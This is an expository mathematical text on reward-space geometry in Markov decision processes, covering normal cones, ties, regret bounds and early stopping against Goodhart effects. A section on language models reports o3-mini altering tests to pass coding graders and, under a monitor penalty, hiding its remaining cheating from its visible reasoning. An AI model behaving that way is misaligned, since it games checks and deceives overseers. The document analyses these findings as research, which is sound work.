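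For a deterministic policy π, any reward can be described by π's |S| values and the |S|(|A|−1) advantages of its unused actions. Any combination of these numbers comes from exactly one reward, F_V plus the advantages. In these coordinates, the cone requires each advantage to be at most zero and leaves the values free.

With full start support, the cone of a vertex therefore has |S|(|A|−1) facets, which are faces one dimension lower than the cone. None of the inequalities is redundant, because one advantage can be zero while all the others are negative. On such a facet, changing π's action in a single state gives an equally good policy. Each facet corresponds to one edge leaving the vertex, and the 10-state problem has 30 of each. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) states more generally that the faces of the occupancy polytope fit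 together in the same way as the faces of the set of policies.

The advantages also give a lower bound on the reward's distance from the cone's boundary. Suppose every unused action has an advantage of −δ or lower. Changing each entry of the reward by at most ε changes V and Q by at most ε/(1−γ) each, so an advantage changes by at most 2ε/(1−γ). The policy therefore stays optimal as long as ε ≤ δ(1−γ)/2. For "stay in both" with u = v = 1, both unused actions have advantage −1, so the policy stays optimal if every entry changes by at most 1/4. This bound is tight, because lowering the reward for "1 stay" by 1/4 and raising those for "1 go" and "2 stay" by 1/4 makes staying and going tie in state 1.

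### The four cones of the two-state example

Reward space in the two-state example has four dimensions, but two of them are shaping. It should therefore be possible to draw all the cones in a plane, and the (u, v) plane will do. Start from a general reward, written (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) with a for staying and b for going. The shaping vector for η = (p, q) is

(p/2, p − q/2, q/2, q − p/2)

To set both "go" rewards to 0, solve p − q/2 = −b₁ and q − p/2 = −b₂. The solution is p = −(4b₁ + 2b₂)/3 and q = −(2b₁ + 4b₂)/3, and the "stay" rewards become

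u = a₁ − 2b₁/3 − b₂/3

v = a₂ − b₁/3 − 2b₂/3

Every reward is thus equivalent to exactly one point of the plane. Its coordinates u and v are the advantages of staying in states 1 and 2, respectively, over the policy "go from both".

For "stay in both", the values are V(1) = 2u and V(2) = 2v. Going once from state 1 gives ½·2v = v, an advantage of v − 2u. Going once from state 2 gives u, an advantage of u − 2v. Neither is positive exactly when u/2 ≤ v ≤ 2u, which also forces u and v to be nonnegative. The other three cones follow in the same way:

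| Policy | V(1), V(2) | Advantages of unused actions | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from both | 0, 0 | 1 stay: u; 2 stay: v | u ≤ 0 and v ≤ 0 |
| Stay in 1, go from 2 | 2u, u | 1 go: −3u/2; 2 stay: v − u/2 | u ≥ 0 and v ≤ u/2 |
| Go from 1, stay in 2 | v, 2v | 1 stay: u − v/2; 2 go: −3v/2 | v ≥ 0 and u ≤ v/2 |
| Stay in both | 2u, 2v | 1 go: v − 2u; 2 go: u − 2v | u/2 ≤ v ≤ 2u |

If both rewards are negative, the decision maker avoids them by moving back and forth between the states. If one state's reward is more than twice the other's, it is worth giving up one step's reward to move to the better state. Staying put in both states is optimal only when the two rewards are within a factor of two of each other. This factor is 1/γ, with γ = 1/2 here. For general γ, the condition is v ≥ γu and u ≥ γv, so with γ = 0.9 the smaller reward must be at least 90% of the larger.

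The penalties draw the same picture. Using the formulas for u and v, a penalty of 1 on each pair in turn gives these points:

- 1 stay: (−1, 0)
- 2 stay: (0, −1)
- 1 go: (2/3, 1/3)
- 2 go: (1/3, 2/3)

The rays from the origin through these four points are the boundaries between the cones. Each deterministic policy leaves two pairs unused, and its cone is the sector between the rays for those two pairs. The cone for "stay in both", for example, lies between the rays through (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). Each ray is perpendicular to the side of the kite where its penalised pair has zero occupancy.

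"Stay in both" is at the bluntest corner of the kite and has the narrowest sector, about 37 degrees wide. The sector for "Go from both" is 90 degrees wide, and the sectors for the other two policies are about 117 degrees each.

Cost constraints can widen a cone. The coin-tossing policy, which always stays in state 1 and stays in state 2 half the time, leaves only "1 go" unused. Without a cost constraint, it is therefore optimal only on the ray v = u/2 with u ≥ 0. The previous section capped the share of time spent on "1 stay" at 2/3, which made this policy a vertex. In the full theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, a cost constraint that holds with equality adds nonnegative multiples of its cost vector to the cone. Here the cost vector is e(1, stay), or (1, 0) in the plane, so the ray widens into the sector 0 ≤ v ≤ u/2. The reward u = 3, v = 1 from the earlier calculation lies inside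 this sector.

### The normal fan

The normal cones of the occupancy polytope form its normal fan. They cover reward space because every reward has at least one optimal occupancy measure. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (Hidajat, 2026) uses the fan to study problems with a fixed number of steps and losses that change over time. The decision maker minimises losses, so converting the cones to rewards reverses their signs. In the paper's example of a film recommender, a user's tastes can shift a long way while documentaries remain the best recommendation, but a small shift near the point of indifference can change which recommendation is best.

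The formula for N(d) depends only on which entries of d are zero. Two occupancy measures that use the same state-action pairs therefore have the same cone, and using more pairs makes the cone smaller. In the example, the cone is a two-dimensional sector at each of the kite's four vertices, a ray on each side, and the origin in the interior. For rewards on a side's ray, the policies at both ends of that side are optimal. In the full four-dimensional reward space, shaping adds two dimensions to each cone.

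Every vertex has a cone with a nonempty interior. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* uses the fact that each vertex is the only maximiser for some reward. If the vertex's policy visits every state, one such reward is the earlier one that gives −1 for forbidden actions, where the forbidden actions are all those the policy doesn't use. These actions then have advantage −1, so the vertex remains the only maximiser for all sufficiently close rewards. The optimal policy is therefore piecewise constant. It stays the same inside a vertex's cone and can change only at the boundary.

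On the boundary, the policies from both sides are optimal, and so are their mixtures. The earlier example with u = 2 and v = 1 lies on the ray between "stay in both" and "stay in 1, go from 2", so the choice in state 2 made no difference. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* adds that when two policies differ in one state, gradually mixing their actions moves the occupancy measure and the value function along their segments at the same rate, for any start distribution.

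If two optimal policies differ in several states, mixing their action probabilities usually traces a curve instead of a segment. The mixtures are still optimal because they use only zero-advantage actions. For the same reason, when every state has positive start probability, any policy that takes one of the two policies' actions in each state is also optimal. "Stay in both" and "go from both" can therefore be optimal together only if all four deterministic policies are, and the sectors of these two policies meet only at the origin.

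When two policies differ only in states that neither reaches, they share a vertex and their cones merge. Suppose every run starts in state 1. "Stay in both" and "stay in 1, go from 2" then share the vertex (1, 0, 0, 0), which leaves three state-action pairs unused. The rays for those pairs span the sector u ≥ 0, v ≤ 2u, which is the union of the two policies' old sectors. The ray that separated the old sectors marked where the best action in state 2 changed, so it is no longer a boundary now that neither policy reaches state 2. The other two sectors are unchanged, so the fan now has three sectors, one for each corner of the triangle.

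### When ties are rare and when they are common

Two different vertices d and d′ have the same return only if r · (d − d′) = 0. This equation describes a hyperplane through the origin, which has zero volume in reward space. There are finitely many pairs of vertices, so the set of all rewards that produce a tie also has zero volume. If the |S||A| entries of the reward are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the optimal occupancy measure is unique with probability 1.

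Instead of choosing rewards that way, people usually use round numbers, leave most entries at zero and give similar situations the same reward. If u and v are each −1, 0 or 1 in the two-state example, three of the nine possible rewards produce ties: (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 0). Any reward with one penalty and zeros elsewhere also produces a tie in this example, because two or more deterministic policies avoid the penalised pair.

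Symmetry has the same effect in larger problems. Suppose a decision maker can move one cell in any of the four directions on a 3 × 3 grid, and the only reward is for entering the top-right corner, where the run effectively ends. Moving up and moving right are equally good in four of the other eight cells, so there are 2⁴ = 16 optimal deterministic policies, not counting the irrelevant choices in the corner. A tiny random change to the rewards would typically leave only one of the 16 optimal, and which one would depend on the change.

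A restricted family of rewards can miss some sectors of the fan entirely or lie partly on the boundary between them. Suppose the reward depends only on the current state, with p in state 1 and q in state 2. The conversion formulas give u = (p − q)/3 and v = −u. This line runs through the sectors of "stay in 1, go from 2" and "go from 1, stay in 2" and touches the other two only at the origin, so "stay in both" is never the unique optimum for a reward of this kind. In the family (0, 0, v, 0), every negative v produces a tie, because both actions in state 1 give zero reward and are equally good as long as the decision maker always leaves state 2. Ties take up half of this family, although they have zero volume in the full space.

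Weighting several reward functions gives another restricted family of rewards. The Pareto front for these objectives consists of the policies for which no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) show that if every state has a positive starting probability, policies at neighbouring vertices of the front differ in only one state for almost all transition probabilities and rewards. The claim that ties have zero volume is separate from this result.

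Suppose the first objective gives a reward of 1 for staying in state 1 and the second gives a reward of 1 for staying in state 2, with weights w and 1−w. As w rises from 0 to 1, the optimal policy changes from "go from 1, stay in 2" to "stay in both" at w = 1/3, and then to "stay in 1, go from 2" at w = 2/3. Each change affects one state. Now suppose the first objective gives −1 for every stay and the second gives 1. The weighted rewards for staying are then u = v = 1 − 2w, which pass through the origin at w = 1/2. There the optimal policy changes both actions at once, from "stay in both" to "go from both". Most small changes to either objective would move the path off the origin and split this jump into single-state changes.

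## What changes, and what is lost, when the reward crosses a boundary?

When the reward crosses a boundary of the normal fan, the optimal occupancy measure jumps from one vertex to another, but the optimal return changes continuously because both vertices have the same return on the boundary. A decision maker who acts on a slightly wrong reward therefore loses little return, even if the error puts the reward in the wrong cone. If the reward is badly wrong, the decision maker can lose most of the attainable return.

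### The policy jumps but the optimal value is continuous

Write J*(r) for the optimal scaled return under the reward r. Some vertex always attains it, so

J*(r) = max r · d, over all vertices d of the occupancy polytope

J* is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of r, one for each vertex, so it is continuous, convex and piecewise linear. Inside the normal cone of a vertex d, J*(r) equals r · d. The gradient of J* there is the occupancy measure d, so raising the reward of one state-action pair by a small amount t raises the optimal value by t · d(s, a).

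In the two-state example with u = 1, the optimal value is

J* = max(3/4, (1 + v)/2, 3v/4)

"Go from both" returns 0 and is never optimal here. The other three policies take turns as v increases:

| Range of v | Optimal policy | Optimal value | Slope in v (share of time on "2 stay") |
|---|---|---|---|
| v < 1/2 | Stay in 1, go from 2 | 3/4 | 0 |
| 1/2 < v < 2 | Stay in both | (1 + v)/2 | 1/2 |
| v > 2 | Go from 1, stay in 2 | 3v/4 | 3/4 |

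The first two pieces meet at v = 1/2, where both equal 3/4, and the last two meet at v = 2, where both equal 3/2. J* is convex, so the slopes can only increase from left to right. As staying in state 2 becomes more rewarding, an optimal policy never spends less time on it.

Crossing v = 1/2 moves the occupancy from (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4) to (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0). The absolute changes in the entries sum to 1, however small the step across the boundary. The largest possible sum is 2, which occurs when the two policies have no state-action pair in common.

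The optimal value, by contrast, changes by no more than the reward does. If each entry of the reward changes by at most ε, each policy's scaled return also changes by at most ε, because the entries of d are nonnegative and sum to 1. The maximum return therefore changes by at most ε. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a preprint on training language models with reinforcement learning, gives the unscaled version, where the optimal action values change by at most ε/(1−γ). That result also covers many problems with infinitely many states and actions.

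The return is guaranteed to be continuous across the boundary only when it is measured with the reward that the policy maximises. Under any other fixed reward q, the return q · d usually jumps when d does. Suppose a second party earns 1 for every step that the decision maker spends in state 2. A tiny change in the decision maker's reward, moving v from just below 1/2 to just above it, doubles the second party's scaled payoff from 1/4 to 1/2.

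*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* studies a second party of this kind, a leader who adds bonuses to a follower's reward to steer the follower. One application is a network defender who plants fake hosts to mislead an attacker. The leader's payoff can drop sharply after a small error in modelling the follower's reward, and it can also depend on how the follower breaks ties. In the two-state example with u = 1 and v = 0, a leader who wants the follower to stay in state 2 needs a bonus above 1/2, since a bonus of exactly 1/2 leaves the follower indifferent. The paper's solution is to choose bonuses that protect the leader against both problems. Such bonuses exist whenever the leader could reach the best possible payoff without spending the whole budget if the follower broke ties in the leader's favour.

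### What acting on a wrong reward costs

Let r be the true reward and r̂ a learned one. Let d* be optimal for r and d̂ optimal for r̂. The regret of acting on the learned reward is r · (d* − d̂), and adding and subtracting r̂ gives

r · (d* − d̂) = (r − r̂) · (d* − d̂) − r̂ · (d̂ − d*)

The last product is at least zero, because d̂ is optimal for r̂. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger, so

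regret ≤ (r − r̂) · (d* − d̂) ≤ (largest entrywise error) × (total absolute occupancy difference)

The occupancy difference is at most 2, so the regret is at most twice the largest entrywise error. Hidajat uses the same inequality to bound the regret from keeping an old policy after the reward changes.

Suppose u = 1, the learned value of v is 1/2 + δ and the true value is 1/2 − δ, for some small δ > 0. Under the learned reward, the optimal policy is "stay in both", whose true return is (3/2 − δ)/2 = 3/4 − δ/2. Under the true reward, the optimal policy is "stay in 1, go from 2", which returns 3/4, so the regret is δ/2. The largest entrywise error is 2δ and the occupancy difference is 1, so the bound is 2δ, four times the regret.

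The bound is loose here for two reasons. Only the reward for "2 stay" is wrong, and the two occupancies differ by 1/2 on that pair, so (r − r̂) · (d* − d̂) is only δ. The discarded term, which is the regret that "stay in 1, go from 2" would have if the learned reward were the true one, accounts for the remaining δ/2.

The factor of 2 cannot be improved in general. Let the true reward be ε for staying and −ε for going in both states, and let the learned reward be 0 everywhere. Every policy is then optimal for the learned reward, including "go from both". Its true return is −ε, while that of "stay in both" is ε, so its regret is 2ε.

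Potential shaping and positive scaling do not change the optimal policies, so the bound also holds after shaping or rescaling r̂ to match r as closely as possible.

### When a jump does harm

The regret bound supports the argument that jumps in the optimal policy are harmless because the value is continuous. Two nearby rewards on opposite sides of a boundary may have optimal policies that behave quite differently, but the two policies perform almost equally well under either reward.

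The argument is weaker when the learned reward is far from the true one. Suppose u is still 1 but the true v is −1, so that staying in state 2 is harmful. "Stay in 1, go from 2" then returns 3/4, and any learned v below 1/2 leads to this policy, however inaccurate it is. A learned v between 1/2 and 2 leads to "stay in both", whose true return is 0. Moving the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore increases the error only from 1.4 to 1.6 but reduces the true return from 3/4 to 0.

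For a true v below 1/2, this drop is (1/2 − v)/2, half the distance from the true v to the boundary at 1/2. It is 0.005 if the true v is 0.49, and 3/4 if it is −1. The true return can therefore jump as the learned reward varies, even though the optimal value is continuous.

The bound of twice the error is also uninformative when the error is large. A scaled return always lies between the smallest and largest entries of the reward, so no policy's regret can exceed the difference between them. In the example, the true entries run from −1 to 1, so regret is at most 2, and any error of 1 or more gives a bound of at least 2. Continuity of the optimal value guarantees a small loss only if the learned reward is already known to be accurate.

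### How much error a policy can absorb

A policy that is optimal well inside its cone remains optimal after moderate errors in the reward. Suppose the vertex d is optimal for r, and compare it with an adjacent vertex d′. If every entry of r may change by up to ε, the gap r · (d − d′) can shrink by at most ε times the total absolute difference between d and d′. The worst case lowers the reward wherever d has the larger entry and raises it wherever d′ does. The robustness radius is therefore

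ρ(r) = min r · (d − d′) / Σₛ,ₐ |d(s, a) − d′(s, a)|, over the vertices d′ adjacent to d

The vertex d remains optimal under every reward change of at most ε per entry if and only if ε ≤ ρ(r). Only the vertices adjacent to d need to be compared with it, because each facet of the normal cone at d corresponds to an edge leaving d.

Take u = 1 and v = 0, where "stay in 1, go from 2" is optimal with a scaled return of 3/4. Its two neighbours give:

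- Stay in both: the return gap is 1/4 and the occupancy difference is 1, so the ratio is 1/4.
- Go from both: the return gap is 3/4 and the occupancy difference is 3/2, so the ratio is 1/2.

The radius is 1/4. The fourth policy, "go from 1, stay in 2", has a gap of 3/4 and a difference of 2, so its ratio of 3/8 doesn't lower the minimum. We can check the radius by lowering the rewards for "1 stay" and "2 go" by 1/4 and raising the reward for "2 stay" by 1/4. "Stay in 1, go from 2" then returns ¾·¾ − ¼·¼ = 1/2, and "stay in both" returns ½·¾ + ½·¼ = 1/2. They tie, so any larger change of the same kind makes "stay in both" better.

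The advantage-based lower bound from the previous section gives only 1/8 for this reward. Hidajat has a similar test, which in this setting allows errors smaller than half the return gap between the optimal vertices and the best other vertex. This test also gives 1/8, because it assumes an occupancy difference of 2, the largest possible, when the actual difference is 1.

The radius is also useful when only the learned reward is known. If every entry of r̂ is within ε of the true reward and ρ(r̂) is at least ε, the true reward must lie in the same cone, so the regret is zero. For example, a learned reward of (1, 0, 0, 0) with errors of at most 0.2 per entry is guaranteed to identify an optimal policy. With errors of up to 0.3 it may not, but the regret is at most 0.6.

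Classical sensitivity analysis in linear programming asks a narrower question: how far can one coefficient of the objective move, with all others fixed, before the optimal solution changes? In an MDP the coefficients are the rewards. For u = 1 and v = 0, "stay in 1, go from 2" remains optimal over these ranges:

| Pair | Current reward | Range when only this reward changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 stay | 1 | 0 or more |
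| 1 go | 0 | up to 3/2 |
| 2 stay | 0 | up to 1/2 |
| 2 go | 0 | −1 to 3 |

The reward of an unused pair can increase by the size of the pair's negative advantage while the policy stays optimal. Raising this reward doesn't change the policy's value function, so the advantage rises by the same amount and reaches zero at the limit. The reward of a used pair affects several comparisons at once, so the reward of "2 go" has both an upper and a lower limit.

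Two reward changes that are each within their own range can together change the optimal policy. For example, lowering the reward for "1 stay" to 0.4 and raising the reward for "2 stay" to 0.3 makes "stay in both" optimal, because 0.3 is more than half of 0.4. A learned reward usually has errors in many entries at once, and the radius covers that case.

### When the reward keeps changing

If the reward changes over time, a decision maker may go on using a policy that was optimal for the previous reward. Hidajat, in a single-author preprint, defines the face-crossing price as the smallest regret that any previously optimal policy has under the new reward. Converted from losses to rewards,

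price = min [J*(r_new) − r_new · d], over all occupancy measures d that were optimal for r_old

With u = 1, when v moves from 0 to 1, the old policy still returns 3/4 but the new optimum returns 1, so keeping the old policy loses 1/4. Keeping it loses nothing when v moves from 0 to −1,000, because it remains optimal.

If the old reward lies on a boundary, several policies are optimal for it, and the regret after the reward changes can depend on which one was chosen. Moving v from 1/2 to 1 has a price of zero, because "stay in both" is optimal before and after. But a decision maker who keeps a policy of leaving state 2 loses 1/4. Hidajat calls this loss the selection error and shows that the regret of keeping a previously optimal policy equals the price plus the selection error.

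The regret can also be calculated without the normal fan. Any policy's regret is the sum of its occupancies times the negated advantages over an optimal policy, by the identity that links the two linear programs. When v = 1, the optimal values are V*(1) = V*(2) = 2, so going from state 2 has an advantage of ½·2 − 2 = −1. The old policy spends a quarter of its time on that pair, so its regret is again 1/4. Hidajat proves the equivalent result for problems with a fixed number of steps. This result reduces the calculation to solving the new problem once and then minimising over the old optimal policies.

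Mistakes that start earlier tend to lose more reward. In a layered problem with H steps and no randomness, if a change makes the old policy wrong from step h onwards and each wrong step loses m in reward, the total loss is (H − h + 1)m. With H = 20, a mistake that begins at the first step loses twenty times as much as one that begins at the last. The loss is smaller if the decision maker can recover before the end. With discounting, a loss of m at every step from time t onwards reduces the scaled return by γᵗm. When γ = 1/2, a loss that starts at t = 3 reduces it by an eighth as much as one that starts at t = 0. Hidajat's experiments match the fixed-horizon formula to within rounding error, which confirms the calculation, though almost no other result was possible.

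Hidajat also shows that the size of a reward change doesn't determine the resulting loss. In two problems, equally large changes to one entry can cause losses that differ by a factor of almost H − 1. The two-state example shows that such a gap can occur within a single environment, although Hidajat claims it requires two. With u = 1, moving v from −0.4 to 0.6 causes a loss of 0.05, and moving it from 0.49 to 1.49 causes a loss of 0.495. Both changes are the same size, but the second loss is about ten times larger because almost all of the second change happens beyond the boundary at v = 1/2. The ratio grows without limit as the endpoint of the first move approaches 1/2.

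The price applies to a decision maker who repeats last round's optimal policy, and other learning methods can behave differently. In Hidajat's one-state experiments, the regret of repeating the old optimum had a correlation of 1.00 with the price and 0.89 with the total change in losses. Across all four methods tested, both correlations were about 0.46. No method avoids regret if crossings are unpredictable. For example, when a fair coin decides each round which of two actions is better by an amount g, every learner loses an average of g/2 per round relative to the better action.

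### Ties in language models

Xu argues that jumps at ties explain some puzzling behaviour of large language models trained by reinforcement learning. In Xu's model, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). If two tokens are tied for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either the only best choice. Xu proves this by raising the optimal action value of the favoured token by ε and working backwards to the reward that produces the new action values. That reward differs from the original by at most (1+γ)ε.

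Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't remove the jump. If a policy splits its probability evenly among m tied actions and a small change in the reward favours one of them, the policy moves a share (m−1)/m of its probability to that action. With u = 1 and v = 1/2, any increase in v switches the policy in state 2 from an even split to always staying, so half the probability moves.

These results are correct for finite MDPs and agree with the normal fan. Xu adds that when the best action is unique, small changes to the reward should change the text only slightly. The conclusion is stronger in a finite MDP, where an optimal policy with strictly best actions doesn't change at all until the reward reaches a boundary.

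The results apply to language models only if the training rewards have ties or near-ties. If a grader gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, many texts can earn the same reward. Xu uses this to explain why models may fail to follow formatting instructions or produce reasoning that doesn't support their answers. The explanation is plausible but doesn't depend on a jump, because a reward that leaves out formatting provides no incentive to follow formatting instructions.

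Xu also says that long and short correct answers tie under such a reward. But if the reward comes with the last token, discounting makes the shorter answer strictly better. The tie requires γ = 1, which Xu's assumptions exclude.

A jump also means a large change in behaviour after a small change in the reward, and the examples in the preprint don't establish that the change in reward was small. One comes from Aggarwal and Welleck, who gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 for every token by which it missed a requested length. An answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, so the penalty can do much more than break ties, which is the role Xu gives it.

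Xu's main example is o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, working on coding tasks. When a grader checked only whether tests passed, attempts to cheat by altering the tests reached nearly 80%. In a follow-up experiment, the developers added a penalty whenever a monitor detected cheating in the model's written reasoning. The model then cheated less often, but its reasoning rarely revealed the cheating that remained. Xu interprets this as a jump from open to hidden cheating, while conceding that the size of the reward change is unknown. A large new penalty could change the best strategy even if the original reward was far from any boundary. Xu replies that the direction of a change matters more than its size. That is true at an exact tie, but inside a cone, a change in any direction has no effect on the optimal policy unless it is large enough to reach the boundary.

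Xu also cites a trade-off between reasoning and obedience that Fu and colleagues measured. After reasoning-focused training, the language model Qwen2.5-7B answered 28% of mathematics problems correctly, up from 14%, but followed every instruction in 10% of its answers, down from 16%. With only one measurement before training and one after, we can't tell whether this was a sudden jump or a gradual trade-off.

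The theorem applies to policies that exactly maximise the reward. As Xu notes, language-model training usually adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty, like a bonus for randomness, makes the best policy unique and continuous in the reward, although the policy can still change steeply if the penalty is weak. Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum. The finite-MDP argument makes sudden changes in language models a reasonable hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the reported failures were such jumps.

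Xu's broader point holds despite these objections. People read a language model's output directly, so a change in behaviour can matter to them even if the measured reward stays the same. In the regret bound, readers who prefer one of two tied outputs have a true reward that differs from the training reward. The size of that difference limits their loss from a jump, and readers who are indifferent between the outputs lose nothing.

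### Pursuing a proxy reward

Optimisation usually improves a policy step by step, and the true return can rise and then fall along the way. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern through the shape of the occupancy polytope.

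One way to compare the true reward with a proxy, the reward that training maximises, is to remove the shaping part of each and measure the angle between what remains. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Steepest ascent moves the occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, this is the direction of the proxy reward with its shaping part removed, and the true return rises as long as the angle between this direction and the true reward is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it turns to follow that face. The proxy return keeps rising, but the new direction may lower the true return.

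The kite from the two-state example is large enough to show this. Let the true reward have u = 1 and v = 0, and let the proxy have u = 1 and v = 0.8. Start from the policy that stays or goes with equal probability, at (x, y) = (1/4, 1/4), where x and y are the shares of time on "1 stay" and "2 stay". Measuring distance across all four entries of the occupancy measure, steepest ascent raises x by 3 for every 2 that it adds to y. The path has two segments:

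| Point on the path | (x, y) | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (8/32, 8/32) | 0.450 | 0.250 |
| Reaches a side of the kite | (17/32, 14/32) | 0.881 | 0.531 |
| End, "stay in both" | (16/32, 16/32) | 0.900 | 0.500 |

At the side, the occupancy of "1 go" has fallen to zero. From there, the path can raise the proxy return further only by shifting time from "1 stay" to "2 stay", which has no true value.

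If a drop like this leaves the final policy worse than an earlier one, the final policy is not optimal for the true reward, so the true reward lies outside that policy's normal cone. But the true reward can lie outside the cone without causing a drop. With a proxy of u = v = 1, steepest ascent goes straight to "stay in both", and the true return rises throughout, from 1/4 to 1/2. Both proxies end at the same policy, with a regret of 1/4, but only the first produces a decline that might alert someone to the problem.

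Karwowski and colleagues use the geometry to decide when to stop. Suppose the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, with θ at most 90 degrees, and the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward is on the far side of the proxy and makes an angle of θ + φ with the step. The true return can fall only if this sum exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

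(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward without its shaping part)

This is the rule in the paper's formal result. The printed pseudocode reverses the inequality and would continue when it should stop.

In the example, the true reward is about 45 degrees from the proxy, so sin θ is about 0.7. On the first segment, the gain per unit of distance equals the length of the projected proxy, so the path continues. Along the side, the gain falls to 0.27 of that length, so the rule stops the path where it meets the side. Stopping there avoids losing 1/32 of true return on the second segment. If the true v had been 1 instead of 0, the second segment would have added 1/32, and stopping would have missed that gain. The proxy and the angle are not enough to tell these cases apart, and the rule is designed for the worse one.

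Karwowski and colleagues found that the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. The environments included grids, grids with a cliff, trees and randomly generated MDPs with up to 512 states. In each environment, they drew two random rewards, took one as the true reward and formed ten proxies by mixing the two in different proportions. The runs used policies that become less random as optimisation increases, which they treat as an approximation to steepest ascent. A three-state demonstration with exact steepest ascent showed the expected changes of direction at the boundary.

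The 19.3% figure applies to random rewards and their mixtures. Proxies that people design or learn from data may go wrong more or less often. The typical fall also appears to have been small. In a follow-up with random MDPs of 8 to 64 states, it averaged just under 3% of the range between the worst and best returns. Falls tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward and when the discount factor was closer to 1.

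Early stopping prevented the true return from falling in every run, but it often gave up considerable true reward. The average loss ranged from about 10% in the random MDPs to about 44% in the cliff grids. Losses varied widely. The median in the random MDPs was only about 0.1%, and in some runs stopping early increased the true reward. The protection also depends on the limit the user sets for the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the actual angle is larger than this limit, the true return may still fall, and if the limit is too generous, the path stops sooner than necessary. Losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward, which is also when early stopping was least needed.

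## How many cones are there, and can they be computed?

When every state has positive start probability, each of the |A|^|S| deterministic policies has its own vertex and its own full-dimensional normal cone. Listing all the cones is feasible only in tiny problems, but checking whether a given reward lies in a given policy's cone is quick. Intermediate options are to follow the optimal policy along a line of rewards, or to compute only the part of the normal fan that meets a small family of rewards.

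### Listing every cone and testing one

With 50 states and 4 actions there are 4⁵⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, deterministic policies. A computer listing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. The boundaries are cones too, because the fan has one cone for every face of the polytope. Each face allows some nonempty set of actions in each state, so there are (2^|A| − 1)^|S| cones in total. In the two-state example this gives 3² = 9 cones, namely the four sectors, the four rays and the origin.

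In problems with a fixed number of steps, the count also grows with the horizon. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) shows that if every state can occur at every step, the number of vertices is the product of the states' action counts, raised to the power of the number of decisions. With two states, two actions per state and ten decisions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 vertices.

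To test whether a policy is optimal for a given reward, we solve |S| linear equations for the policy's values V(s) and then check the signs of the advantages of its |S|(|A|−1) unused actions. With 50 states and 4 actions, solving the 50 equations and checking the 150 signs takes roughly 50,000 multiplications. If the policy never visits some states, we first replace its actions there with the best available ones.

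Finding the cone that contains a given reward is also manageable, because it only requires solving the MDP once.

### Following a line of rewards

Suppose the reward moves along a line, r(t) = r₀ + t·c, where r₀ and c are fixed reward vectors. For a fixed policy, values and advantages are linear in the reward, so each advantage is a linear function of t:

Adv_t(s, a) = Adv₀(s, a) + t · Adv_c(s, a)

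Here Adv₀ and Adv_c are the policy's advantages under r₀ and c. Parametric linear programming uses this to trace the optimal policy along the line. It solves the MDP at the starting point, finds the first unused action whose advantage rises to zero, switches to that action, and repeats. Each switch moves along one edge of the occupancy polytope. Past the switching point, the old action has a negative advantage relative to the new policy.

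In the two-state example, let u = 1 and let v rise from 0:

| Start of range | Optimal policy | Advantages of unused actions | First to reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | Stay in 1, go from 2 | 1 go: −3/2; 2 stay: v − 1/2 | 2 stay, at v = 1/2 |
| v = 1/2 | Stay in both | 1 go: v − 2; 2 go: 1 − 2v | 1 go, at v = 2 |
| v = 2 | Go from 1, stay in 2 | 1 stay: 1 − v/2; 2 go: −3v/2 | none |

In the last row both advantages fall as v rises, so the policy stays optimal for every larger v. The procedure recovers the two breakpoints found earlier, 1/2 and 2, without evaluating "go from both".

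Two advantages may reach zero together, as when u = v = t and t rises through 0. The procedure then switches one action, moves a distance of zero and switches the other. With many ties at once, it needs a tie-breaking rule, or it could repeat the same switches forever.

Another approach, the Eisner-Severance method, needs only a solver that returns an optimal policy for one reward at a time. As described in *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues, 2025), it solves the problem at both ends of an interval and finds the point where the two resulting policies have equal returns. If no policy does better at that point, it is a breakpoint. Otherwise, the method splits the interval there and repeats the process on each part.

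For v between 0 and 3, the two end policies return 3/4 and 3v/4, which are equal at v = 1. "Stay in both" returns 1 there, so the method splits the interval at that point. The left and right halves then give the breakpoints 1/2 and 2, for a total of five calls to the solver. In general, if B policies are needed to cover the interval, the method makes between 2B − 1 and 3B − 2 calls.

### How many breakpoints can a line have?

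Both methods take time proportional to the number of breakpoints. A normal cone is convex, so a line meets it in at most one interval. This limits the number of breakpoints to |A|^|S| − 1, a weak bound because it grows exponentially with the number of states.

For linear programs in general, the count can be exponential. Nemesch and colleagues cite a construction by Murty with n variables and n/2 constraints, in which 2^(n/2) solutions become optimal in turn as a single parameter varies. Murty's programs are not MDPs, so they do not establish the worst-case count for MDPs.

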